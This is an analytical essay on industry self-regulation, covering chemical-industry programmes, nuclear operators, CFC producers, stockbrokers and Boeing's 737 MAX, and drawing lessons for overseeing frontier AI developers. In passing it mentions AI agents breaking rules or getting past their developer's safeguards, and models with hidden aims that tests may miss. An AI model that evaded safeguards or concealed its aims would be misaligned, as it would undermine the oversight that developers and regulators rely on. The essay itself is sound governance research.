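| | Clean company | Dirty company |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of joining without checks | 5 | 10 |
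| Cost of joining without checks | 6 | 6 |
| Benefit of joining with checks | 8 | 12 |
| Cost of joining with checks | 6 | 26 |

When a clean company and a dirty one can both join a voluntary programme that has no checks, only the dirty one joins. Economists call this adverse selection. Adding checks makes membership more valuable, because only the clean company then joins and customers can use it to tell the two apart.

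*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Nash of whether four trade-association programmes attracted polluters. The study covered more than 4,000 American companies that made chemicals, textiles, pulp or paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox presents expulsion as a speculative explanation for the difference. Four programmes are too few to prove it, since they also differed in many other ways.

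Lenox thinks that Responsible Care survived because a few large companies, such as Dow and DuPont, gained enough from the industry's reputation to continue with the programme despite its bad members. Their presence also helped the other members hide poor performance. An AI accord could develop in the same way if one or two careful developers made it respectable and the rest signed it to appear careful too. Expelling a frontier developer would also be harder than expelling one of 180 chemical companies, because an accord that lost one of its five or six main members would look like a failure.

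### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching each member plant with similar non-member plants instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

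The two estimates differ widely. Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe, so it may leave some selection bias. The instruments were based on regulatory pressure over pollution, and the estimate based on them would be biased if that pressure also made plants safer, for example by prompting managers to replace old equipment. It is therefore more believable that the effect was favourable than that it was as large as 69%.

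The same programme could plausibly reduce accidents while pollution got worse, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and attracts publicity. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, who may never find out where it came from. If this explanation is right, the programme worked mainly where improvement already suited the companies.

Chemical companies also had an interest in preventing each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did more financial harm to the rest of the industry after Bhopal than before it. This spillover shrank once Responsible Care was running. Members therefore benefited whether or not they polluted less. A trade association can protect its members by improving their conduct or their image, and improving their image may serve them just as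 well.

### Adding outside certification

The association eventually reformed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an official of Responsible Care responded to the research by saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also had to hire accredited auditors to certify their management systems. They had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

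Later studies found no sign that certification worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members with the change among non-members over the same period. If members' emissions fell from 100 to 80 while non-members' fell from 70 to 50, both fell by 20, and the method would estimate no effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same method to study accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

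This doesn't prove that certification had no effect. The association announced its reforms three years before certification began, so some members may have improved early, which would make the change in 2005 look smaller. The law had also come to require more of the programme's activities. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. If companies already had to do most of these activities, auditors had less to add.

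But the auditors were also checking the wrong thing if the aim was to cut pollution. They confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard set no limit on emissions. In Gujarat, auditors measured chimney emissions, and a regulator could close the factory. A certifier of AI developers could repeat the chemical industry's mistake by checking a developer's committees and procedures instead of its models, which would encourage symbolic compliance.

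### Better results from ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and the chemical industry modelled its certification on it. Like Responsible Care, it requires companies to set up a management system but doesn't limit their emissions. Yet *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that, among more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. A companion paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, covered about 3,700 facilities and found that certified ones also spent less time in violation of the law. Both papers controlled for each facility's past record and tried to correct for selection.

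They suggest that the standard addresses two kinds of violation. Outside audits discourage deliberate cheating, while the management system helps companies comply when they don't know a rule or haven't noticed a problem. The second mechanism resembles what may have happened in California, where random safety inspections seem to have saved employers money by revealing dangers they had missed.

ISO 14001 certification is also expensive enough to deter some companies that want only the label. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and the audit could uncover violations that a regulator might punish. In return, companies got a label that customers and officials recognised. Ford required its suppliers to obtain certification, and a Wisconsin regulator called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among such programmes.

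Other studies have had mixed results. Vidovic and colleagues' draft describes one by Toffel that also found larger reductions at certified facilities, but another by King and colleagues found no link between certification and lower emissions.

Selection may explain part of the difference in results between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. A factory manager who seeks ISO certification has probably already decided to take the environment more seriously, and statistical controls based on past records can't fully capture a recent change of mind. The chemical association required all its members to be certified, including those that didn't want to be. The null result for Responsible Care may therefore be a better guide to the effects of imposing certification on reluctant companies, and the ISO result a better guide to the effects of voluntary certification. Opt-in certification for AI would at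 first be more like ISO 14001, but might become more like Responsible Care if every developer needed a certificate for legal protection.

### What regulators add

Some promises of self-regulation change conduct. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

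Their finding about threats complicates Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a company accepts a voluntary agreement because of the threat of a law. A threat can get more companies to sign, but the extra companies would rather not have signed and may be the least likely to keep the agreement. Legislators who use a threat to obtain promises would therefore need to monitor compliance afterwards.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) reports that plants with lower compliance costs were more likely to seek certification under Mexico's Clean Industry programme. The authorities seem to have treated certification as a sign that a plant needed less attention, and this helped them target their inspections. A voluntary programme can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't change its members, as long as inspectors visit the companies that stay out.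 Sorting frontier AI developers this way would be less useful because there are only a handful of them, but a regulator could still look first at any that refused certification.

Publicizing an inspection's findings can improve safety at other workplaces. In 2009, the US workplace-safety agency began to issue press releases about employers with large fines, generally those above about $40,000. Employers fined just above and just below this cutoff were probably similar, so chance largely determined which of them were publicized. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this comparison to show that similar workplaces nearby committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries after a press release. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

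The press release had a remarkably large effect for a page of text, but the agency could write it only because an inspector had visited, found violations and imposed a fine. The estimate also concerns the effect on *other* employers. An ordinary inspection has little influence on them because they may never hear of it, so it takes many inspections to match one news story. Frontier developers already follow one another closely, and the press covers them heavily, so they might learn less from an official announcement. The announcement could still matter to customers and recruits. If California's Attorney General found that a developer had broken its own safety framework, the finding might cost the company far more in lost business than the $1 million fine.

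### When safety and profit go together

Self-interested compliance works only if safety pays, and studies of airlines, nuclear power and banking help to show when it does.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was stronger among smaller carriers. An airline short of money may put off maintenance or spend less on training. Another possibility is that bad managers cause both losses and accidents, in which case more money alone wouldn't make an airline safer.

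Rose's result concerns whether profit leads to safety, but a rule that relies on self-interest works only if safety is profitable. An airline might spend more on safety when it is rich because it can afford to, even if the spending never pays for itself. The result does suggest monitoring AI developers more closely when they are running out of money. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which a team with a comfortable lead can take more care.

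Nuclear power is a better test of whether safety leads to profit. When American states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Under the old system, regulators set prices so utilities could recover their costs, including many of the costs of a badly run plant. These companies earned money only by selling electricity. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

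*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that utilities had kept. Its safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it seemed to improve on some measures.

A plausible reason is that an unsafe reactor often has to stop, and a stopped reactor earns nothing. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so a month's shutdown would cost its owner about $29 million in sales. The owner bears that loss almost immediately. The government also had inspectors at every plant and could order a reactor to close, and the industry had its own inspectorate. Hausman's finding therefore shows that the profit motive did no visible damage under strict supervision, but not what the new owners would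 have done without that supervision.

Banks faced the opposite incentive. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky each loan was. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. If a €100 loan normally required €8 of capital, a model that halved the loan's risk weight would reduce this to €4, and the bank could use the other €4 to lend more.

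Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German loan records from when banks were switching to their own models for predicting defaults. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under both systems. The default rates that banks predicted with their models and reported to their regulator were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. In the 2022 version, the researchers also found that banks with more to gain from underreporting did so by a larger amount.

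The banks probably did not underestimate the risk by honest mistake, because they charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer. They seem to have known the real risk and priced the loans correctly while reporting a lower figure. The regulator had approved the models, but a model has so many adjustable parts that an outsider can hardly tell whether it understates risk until the loans default.

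Poor safety cost the reactor's owner money within days, and anyone could see that the plant was shut down. The bank gained immediately from underreporting, while the losses came years later and could fall partly on creditors or taxpayers. Who bore the losses, and when, probably explains more than any difference in character between bankers and engineers.

AI developers' financial interests can work both for and against safety. If a government could order a model offline after a safety failure, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $137 million in sales each day, so it would have good reason to prevent the failure. But developers also judge the risk of their own models under their own safety frameworks. Finding a model dangerous can delay its release by months, while finding it safe lets the company start selling. With that much money at stake, a company can reach a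 convenient answer without lying, simply by ending its search for problems a little early.

### Results that depend on counting

In the Tuck article, King says effective programmes share three features: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care's experience suggests that auditors also need to examine the harm itself or something closely tied to it, and that someone has to be willing to act on what they find. METR and Apollo may produce better evidence about AI developers than the chemical industry's auditors did about their clients, but no American regulator is required to act on it.

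All of this research depended on data that someone had already collected. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because a law made factories report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The companies reported those figures themselves, and members of Responsible Care may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully. AI developers that report incidents more carefully could likewise look less safe.

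Chemical accidents were also common enough to study. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates imply that without the programme there would be about 4 accidents a year per 100 plants, or more than 100 a year across their sample. But like the inspection experiments, their study can't show whether the rarest disasters, such as another Bhopal, became less likely. Hausman's study likewise measures fires and unplanned shutdowns, which are only warning signs of a meltdown.

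Frontier AI also lacks a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in a draft that in concentrated industries, nearly every company tends to join a programme at about the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. The leaders of six technology companies announced the White House accord together. Anthropic and OpenAI took in embedded evaluators within about a month of each other. If their models become safer next year, researchers will struggle to tell whether the evaluators were responsible.

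Behn and colleagues caught the banks by comparing their predictions with what later happened, which doesn't require a comparison group. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, but a developer could also be required to predict how often its AI agents will break rules or get past its safeguards over the next six months. If an evaluator with access to the logs kept finding twice as many failures as the developer had forecast, regulators would have a reason to distrust its estimates of catastrophic risk too.

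## Four regulated industries

An average over thousands of factories can hide why a rule worked or failed at one company. Letters, inspection reports and testimony sometimes show why. This section covers American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals, American stockbrokers, and Boeing's 737 MAX. The same questions apply to each: did complying benefit the company, could others see who complied, did anyone know how to fix the problem, how was the rule enforced, and who inside the company had to act?

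### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion and the reactor never ran again.

A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, but the crew recovered in time. One of the manufacturer's engineers then warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions. That was much of the remedy, but the industry had no reliable way to pass it on, and the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

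Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants visit each site about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so executives whose plants have done badly have to face peers who know it.

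Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, explains why utilities put up with this. An accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against every utility. After Three Mile Island, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped granting new operating licences for nearly a year, even to companies that had done nothing wrong. Careful operators were hostages to careless ones, which gave them a reason to help police the industry.

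To see how this changes incentives, suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $1 billion and each of 50 other utilities $100 million. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000 is worth $1 million to the owner and $5 million to the others combined. If it costs $3 million, the owner won't take it unprompted, but the others should be willing to press for it. Trout calls the equivalent accident in frontier AI an "AI Three Mile Island".

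INPO had an advantage that a similar body for AI would lack. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that looked safer than its rivals might gain from their accident. One developer's accident would harm the others only if the public and legislators blamed the whole industry.

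### What stood behind the institute

Insurance also gave nuclear operators a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator has to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with prompting the industry to create INPO in 1979. But the law then capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, and Congress didn't raise the cap to $63 million until 1988. Fear of losing public permission to operate was probably a stronger motive.

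The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gave INPO more direct leverage. It covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost power, and it considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but according to Devanney, it would be nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without it.

The NRC could shut a plant down, which was a stronger penalty than a higher premium. In 1987, it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. After the shutdown, INPO's president told the owner's directors that the company's management was at fault, and the chief executive soon left. One of Devanney's readers recalls INPO forcing out a couple of chief executives by threatening their companies' insurance.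 This is only an anecdote, but it also suggests that INPO's influence depended on reaching companies' top leadership.

The NRC still has this power. It sorts reactors into five performance categories, and reactors in the worst category have to shut down. In its assessment published in 2026, the NRC placed no reactor in the worst three categories.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. Better operation therefore paid for itself, as Hausman's study of reactor sales also suggests. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every operator joined and there are no non-members for comparison. Other things also changed during this period. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and several poorly performing reactors closed. In 2000,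 the NRC introduced a new inspection system to correct weaknesses in its oversight, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams and names INPO as one of several organisations that helped. Since INPO keeps its grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether plants improved after receiving bad ones. Confidentiality may make operators more candid with inspectors, but it also means the public has to trust a body that the industry runs. When INPO described its governance in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, all 14 directors were chief executives or presidents of member utilities.

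INPO had existed for more than 20 years by 2002, but neither it nor the NRC prevented a near miss that year at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. Workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner.

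### Why DuPont changed its mind

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health. For more than a decade afterward, it resisted most proposals to restrict them.

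Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace how this position changed. Consumers turned against CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. The ban left American producers with too much capacity and thin profits. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because no customer would pay more for a new chemical while CFCs were still on sale.

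The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica revived the threat of regulation. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Steed and McFarland, began an internal review and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. Steed also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont's senior managers accepted the scientists' conclusion, and in September the company publicly supported international limits.

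International limits could also make DuPont money. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because the coolant was a small part of their costs. But DuPont could profit this way only if everyone had to switch. In prisoner's dilemma terms, a binding rule removed the advantage a rival would have gained by continuing to sell cheap CFCs.

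DuPont still resisted a rapid phase-out. A Greenpeace report, *Du Pont*, quotes a letter of March 4, 1988, in which the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel with McFarland as its only industry member reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere. Within a week of the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

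DuPont's financial interests were much the same on March 4 as at the end of the month, so profit doesn't explain the timing. Despite its size, DuPont could abandon a major product within a week partly because of the science, and partly because it had already begun planning for substitutes and had scientists whose warnings reached senior managers. One of its vice-presidents also argued that if DuPont waited, rivals would announce a withdrawal first and get the credit.

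The switch turned out less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies moved to cleaning methods that didn't use CFCs, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and later restricted some of the substitutes. A company can support a rule because it expects to profit from it, and might turn against the rule if that forecast proves wrong before the rule becomes binding.

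### Making it costly to stay outside the treaty

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrialised members to halve their production and use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. To deal with countries that might stay out and take over the trade, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also agreed to draw up a list of products containing those chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members.

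A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers instead of gaining them. Brack notes an exception for non-members that submitted data showing they kept to the limits, so the measures punished exceeding the limits more than refusing to sign. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) adds that nearly all the main producing and consuming countries signed at the start, which made the trade barriers hard to ignore. Andersen and colleagues took part in many of these events, so they know the details but may overstate the treaty's success.

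Few companies made CFCs, and the industry had already developed a system for reporting its production. This made compliance easier to monitor than it would be for software, which a developer can copy without any shipments to trace.

### Which substitutes existed in 1987

Historical sources offer mixed support for the claim that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were ready. If true, the claim would support the view that governance must wait for technology. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), an official review, examined the uses one by one, and its findings can be combined with those of Andersen and colleagues.

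| Use | What existed in 1987 | What followed the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays | Other propellants, pumps, roll-ons | Wider adoption, with exceptions for some medicines |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22, which companies already made in bulk | US approval for this use in 1988 |
| Cleaning electronics | Some alternatives, but no universal substitute | Water-based cleaning as good as CFCs, and soldering that needed no cleaning |
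| Refrigerators and car air conditioning | Ways to save and recycle coolant; HFC-134a in laboratories | Recycling machines for car workshops, then commercial HFC-134a |
| Fire-fighting halons | No equivalent chemical | An end to routine releases in tests and training |

HFC-134a, the leading candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators and cars, was a known molecule but not yet a commercial product. In March 1988, DuPont said that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The company had recently found that a promising solvent was highly toxic to laboratory animals, and HFC-134a still had to pass its own tests. Six months later, DuPont announced that commercial production would begin in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*.

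*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested whether the treaty itself prompted new work. Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with those on industrial chemicals the treaty did not affect. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to their earlier level. A second method, which used a weighted mix of chemicals as a closer comparison group, gave an increase of about 135%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are large.

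Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and the rise became statistically clear only in 1989. If companies had already had the answers and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, we would expect a burst of patents straight after signing, as each company tried to file before its rivals. Companies did have some earlier knowledge to build on. C2ES (2015) notes that they had developed and patented some production processes for this family of chemicals in response to the 1974 warning.

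Dugoua's result also qualifies Barrett's argument that treaties attract many countries only when cooperation achieves little. Governments agreed to the first cuts because they expected the costs to be manageable, and the research that followed made further cuts cheaper. They agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992. If they had demanded a substitute for every use before signing, companies would have had little reason to develop substitutes.

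The first cuts in CFC use were fairly easy, though. Britain halved its use between 1986 and 1989, almost ten years ahead of the treaty's requirement, according to Hansard (1990). This suggests that the existing-technology condition should apply to the next step a rule requires, not to its final goal.

Halons are an even better example because they had no equivalent substitute in 1989, yet wealthy countries stopped producing them in 1994, earlier than any other major ozone-depleting substance. Andersen and colleagues report that testing and training accounted for 90% of halon emissions. People had been looking for a new chemical, but users could solve much of the problem by no longer releasing halons in drills, protecting most electronics with water sprinklers and saving existing stocks for essential uses.

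Chemists also knew that a good substitute had to behave much like a CFC but contain less chlorine or none, and laboratories could measure its toxicity and its effect on ozone. A rule on AI might similarly lead to better chip monitors, because engineers can specify what a monitor must detect. Relying on a rule to produce a test for hidden aims in a model would be riskier, because nobody yet knows how to tell whether such a test works.

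### Stockbrokers under compulsory self-regulation

American securities law combines self-regulation with federal power. Since 1934, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has supervised private bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members. The main one for stockbrokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how this system works and proposes copying it for frontier AI.

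FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and a brokerage can't trade securities for the public without joining. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA can inspect members, fine them or bar them from the business, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Complying is usually in a broker's interest because expulsion would end their career. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a much weaker penalty, since a company could leave it and still sell chemicals.

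FINRA can also revise its rules faster than Congress can change laws. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

But compulsory membership doesn't stop members from acting together against their customers. In 1994, the finance professors Christie and Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. A dealer might offer to buy at $20 and sell at $20.25, but not at $20.125. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose $250 to the dealer instead of $125. FINRA's predecessor, which regulated these dealers, had not stopped the practice, and the SEC later required it to increase public representation on its board.

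An AI version would need an exemption from antitrust law, and the Nasdaq case shows why the exemption should be narrow. Developers could use the same meetings to agree on a slower release schedule that improved safety, or on one that mainly protected their profits.

Bernie Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, exposed another weakness. Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, but he ran the fraud through an investment-advice business that FINRA did not oversee. The SEC did have authority over that business, but missed the fraud despite several detailed warnings. A second regulator helps only if it examines what the first one doesn't and acts on the warnings it receives. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

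### A FINRA for frontier AI

The idea gained powerful supporters in 2026. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reported that in July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, called for an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Days later, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) said the FINRA model appeals as a middle option between free markets and direct control. In December, it was still only one of several ideas under discussion (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

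*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Congress would require frontier developers to join a self-regulatory body, starting with those that had trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. The body's staff would inspect developers throughout each model's life, even if the model is used only internally. The body's rules would need approval from a federal agency built around the government's existing centre for testing AI. The agency could also write its own rules if the body failed to act, and could punish developers directly.

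Thomas would give independent directors a majority on the board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, whereas INPO's directors all came from its members. An independent majority matters more in AI because the developers compete and some have financial ties to each other, such as Google's stake in Anthropic. With only five or six developers, two or three could dominate the industry's seats.

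The money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. As with Gujarat's central fund, no developer could then threaten to withdraw its fee from a strict inspector. Inspectors would still need a reason to enforce the rules. Thomas expects developers to demand enforcement against their rivals, since any rule will burden some developers more than others. But developers that expect to be inspected themselves might prefer to leave each other alone, so the federal agency's power to step in is probably the better safeguard.

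The design also gives safety staff some independence from their employers. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who could warn the body's board of new dangers. Those who approve required tests might need a licence from the body. The licence would make them personally accountable, and they would keep it if they changed jobs. An engineer under pressure to approve a model would have a professional reason to refuse, but that might not outweigh the risk of losing valuable shares in the company.

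Like Trout's insurance mandate, compulsory membership requires a law. Courts also limit how much power Congress can give to private groups, so a federal agency would need the final say. Thomas suggests the president could start with a voluntary version and make its standards a condition of federal contracts. Until Congress acted, though, a developer that didn't want those contracts could stay out.

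The comparison with FINRA is weakest on what the rules should require. A stock exchange can tell from its records whether a broker gave a customer a bad price. In Thomas's example, a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must pass further tests before release. This rule works only if the tests measure the danger. Tabassi and Duffy argue that choosing the institution's form was never the hard part. Even a body with legal power and independent directors could end up reliably enforcing a poor test.

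### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a company can fail to prevent a disaster even when prevention is clearly in its interest. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia 132 days later, killing 346 people in total. Authorities around the world grounded the plane, and the crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

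The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA has too few specialists to examine every part, and the manufacturer's engineers know the plane best. But the manufacturer still decides these employees' pay and promotion. In its 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

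The committee also found that Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Drawing attention to MCAS could have led regulators to require that training, and Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that evidence misled the regulator. Boeing argued that a version of the system had worked well on a military tanker, but the MAX's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a safety test of one model as evidence about the next, or by testing a model without the tools it will have in use.

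Boeing had seen warning signs before the first crash. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test but did not report it to the agency.

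The enormous cost of a crash didn't prevent this, partly because managers act on their own estimate of the risk. Suppose that extra training would have cost Boeing $250 million in discounts on 250 planes, and that skipping it risked a $20 billion loss. Training would have seemed financially worthwhile only if managers thought it would cut the chance of that loss by at least 1.25 percentage points. Managers who assumed that pilots would respond in time could believe the chance was far smaller. The discount was also immediate and easy to calculate, and the programme's managers had a launch date to meet.

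The first crash should have changed the estimate of the risk. In December 2018, an FAA analysis predicted that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Boeing was working on new software, and the FAA had reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure. Both let the plane keep flying because they believed these steps would be enough for a few months. Grounding the fleet would have immediately cost Boeing a lot of money, while the danger in any one month still seemed small.

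Boeing's eventual fix made MCAS compare both sensors, limited how often it could activate, and ensured that pilots could overpower it. Regulators also required simulator training. In 2020, Congress passed a law to strengthen the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf and to protect them from interference. Those employees had needed a way to report bad news without going through the managers who wanted the plane certified.

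### Comparing the cases

The table gives a short answer to each question.

| | Nuclear operators | CFC producers | Stockbrokers | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did complying pay? | Mostly: safer plants ran more often | For DuPont, if rivals had to switch too | Usually, but members could gain by colluding | Yes in hindsight, but managers underestimated the risk |
| Could others see it? | Peer inspectors could; the public could not | Largely, through production and trade data | Ordinary trades, yes; hidden fraud, often not | The FAA relied heavily on what Boeing reported |
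| Did anyone know the remedy? | Mostly | For some uses; research supplied the rest | Mostly | Yes |
| What stood behind the rule? | NRC shutdowns, insurance | Threat of US law, trade bans | SEC, expulsion, courts | FAA certification, lawsuits, lost sales |
| Who had to act? | Chief executives and plant managers | Company scientists and senior managers | Brokerage managers and compliance staff | Delegated engineers and programme managers |

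Case histories can show what is possible. DuPont's conversion shows that a dominant company can support a rule against its own product, and Boeing's crashes show that a company can be careless even when it has a lot to lose. Case histories can also rule out simple explanations. The DuPont chairman's letter, for example, rules out the idea that profit alone set the date of the phase-out. But they can't show how often these things happen, because writers tend to choose famous successes and disasters and rarely cover ordinary companies that followed the rules.

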